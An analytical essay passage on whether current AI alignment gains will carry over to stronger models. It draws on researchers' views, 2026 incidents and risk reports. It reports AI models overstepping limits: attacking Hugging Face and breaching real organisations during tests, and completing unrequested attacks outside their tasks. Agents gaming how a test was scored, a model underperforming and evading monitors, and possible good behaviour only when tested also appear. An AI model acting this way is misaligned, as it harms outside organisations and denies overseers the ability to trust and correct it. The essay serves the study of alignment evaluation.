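### The case that it is mostly progress on an easier problem

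Leike himself supplies much of the opposing argument. He says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. They rely on this understanding to write training data, study transcripts and decide whether a change has helped. Once they can't understand the output, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved. The researcher with two models would face the same problem without her answer key.

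Benson-Tilsen doubts that most current alignment work leads towards a solution at all. He compared most leading research to ancient Greeks trying to reach the Moon by sketching it. Some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might lead to telescopes and eventually to camera lenses that a Moon mission could use. Some other experiments are like mixing substances at random, which might lead to explosives and then to rocket fuel. Most work in agent foundations is like mathematicians amusing themselves, which leads to calculus after a very long time. He also imagines an approach nobody knows of that would get the Greeks to the Moon within a century.

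A Greek astronomer whose sketches improved every year would have felt steady progress without getting any closer to a rocket. The comparison illustrates Benson-Tilsen's position but isn't evidence for it. We can tell which Greek crafts led towards the Moon because people eventually got there, and we don't have that hindsight with alignment. His main reason for doubt is that researchers have hardly begun to investigate basic questions such as what values are. A commenter on his post argued more narrowly that nobody at Anthropic seems to have a scientific theory that would justify extreme confidence that a method will still work on future models.

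Dearnaley describes two beliefs that would make this kind of pessimism plausible. One is that much of today's work won't carry over to superhuman systems, or will even mislead people about them. The other is that a solution requires an abstract advance that very few people, if any, are working on. He is unconvinced, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and patching the gaps, and hoping that one special discovery will save everyone sounds to him more like wishful thinking. But he acknowledges that air safety depended on aerodynamics, and that alignment may lack a comparable theory.

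The sceptics have more concrete evidence in the results for Astra, which OpenAI found better behaved than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes out while working, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring.

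Transformer added that Astra is remarkably aware of when it is being tested, so it might be behaving well to pass. Leike had considered the same worry about Anthropic's models. His best guess was that test awareness had a minor effect compared with the real improvement. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the finished model was less aware of them and better behaved. He said he couldn't speak for other companies' models. Astra's results are worrying for the target problem even if its good behaviour is genuine, because they suggest that people could be losing one of their ways of checking models.

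### What each view predicts

Under both views, audit scores can be expected to keep rising, because developers use them to guide training. Another record score is therefore about equally likely whichever view is right, and should hardly change anyone's mind.

If the gains carry over to aligning stronger models, models that do better in tests should also do better in situations nobody planned for, and improvement should continue as people become less able to check the work. If the gains apply only to an easier problem, they should fade as checking gets harder. Benson-Tilsen could be right even if every current model behaved perfectly. When a current model does something harmful that people notice and understand, it has failed at the easier problem, which is bad news for everyone but only indirect evidence about aligning stronger models.

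### The incidents of 2026

In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). In its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

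In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Faulty test set-ups explain why the attacks reached real companies. A model told to break into a simulated network might not realise that it has reached a real one. But poor isolation doesn't explain why so many of OpenAI's agents targeted the scoring, or the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI's tests worked as intended and revealed a problem before release.

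Growing stakes explain more, because a weaker model with the same tendencies would have failed to break in, and perhaps nobody would have noticed that it tried. Incidents can therefore become more serious even as models become less prone to cause them, as one would expect from Barak's assessment.

The best evidence that the measured gains are misleading comes from comparing two models on the same test. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put Astra in an environment similar to those behind the summer's incidents. The Next Web reported AISI's figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Astra did this more than four times as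 often as Sol, although it had received half as many serious flags in OpenAI's simulation.

Even this comparison mixes willingness to attack with skill, because the figures count only completed attacks. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. They would then complete attacks in about 6.3% and 29.2% of runs, even though Astra was no more willing to attack. Counting attempts separately would show whether the models differ in willingness.

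The incidents are fairly good evidence that a model's behaviour in a developer's tests doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. They are much weaker evidence that today's methods will fail on systems people can't check, because people could work out what went wrong in these cases.

### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misaligned actions by its models will contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these assessments, published in October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic qualified its rating for Mythos Preview.

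| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, unchanged since Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | All models covered by the company's risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low, unchanged since August |

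Anthropic raised its risk rating before Opus 5.5 came out, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents were disclosed and does not mention a worse test score as a reason. Someone who compared only the ratings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would mistake this change for evidence that the newer model was more dangerous.

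In a test of whether models stay within their assigned limits, Opus 5.5 tried to get round them about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic said that every attempt was minor and that the model reported each one itself. The company had also added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests. This makes the tests more realistic, but a good score might show only that developers have dealt with the last set of incidents.

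The higher rating is therefore evidence that Anthropic had been too confident in its assessment, which partly supports the sceptics. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in current ones. That argument is reasonable when each model resembles the last, but less so for a system unlike any before it. One limitation the report lists is that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

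Outsiders have had little chance to check the rating. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument on METR's behalf in October, but relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while the company checked it. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

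### Observations that would separate the two views

People on either side can interpret the 2026 incidents to suit their view. This would be harder if they had agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence of progress.

| Observation | If the gains carry over | If the gains belong to an easier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tests based on incidents that happened after developers finished training a model | Newer models do better on these too | Newer models do better only on familiar kinds of test |
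| Attempts to exceed limits in the same outside test, counted whether or not they succeed | Fall from one model to the next | Stay level or rise while developers' own scores improve |
| Behaviour when a model shows no sign of suspecting a test | Gets closer to its behaviour in tests | Gets further from its behaviour in tests |
| Training guided only by overseers who can't fully check the work, with experts marking the result at the end | Most of the improvement survives | The improvement shrinks as the overseers know less |
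| Alignment research by AI systems, with errors that experts have planted and the reviewers don't know about | Reviewers keep finding most of the errors | Reviewers miss more of them as the systems become more capable |

Tests with weak overseers and planted errors would provide the most evidence about aligning stronger models, because they remove some of people's ability to check a model's work. The planted errors would also test Leike's plan, which relies on people being able to review an automated researcher's work. The other observations would mainly show whether today's scores hold up outside the developers' own tests.

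Dearnaley's 10–20% figure could be made testable too. He measured progress against Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known 2022 list of reasons to expect alignment to fail. Every year, Dearnaley and a critic could each mark the items they thought researchers had dealt with, and say beforehand what would persuade them to cross off the next one.

The tests in the table might not persuade Benson-Tilsen, since they all still rely on somebody who knows the right answer. Predictions about future models might do more. Before training a new model, a developer could write down which of its alignment methods will keep working, which will fail, and why. If its predictions were right several times in a row, including the predicted failures, it would have the beginnings of a theory about how alignment methods behave as models change. If its predictions were no more accurate than assuming the next model will be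 like the last, the gains probably came from trial and error, which stops working when people can no longer see the errors.
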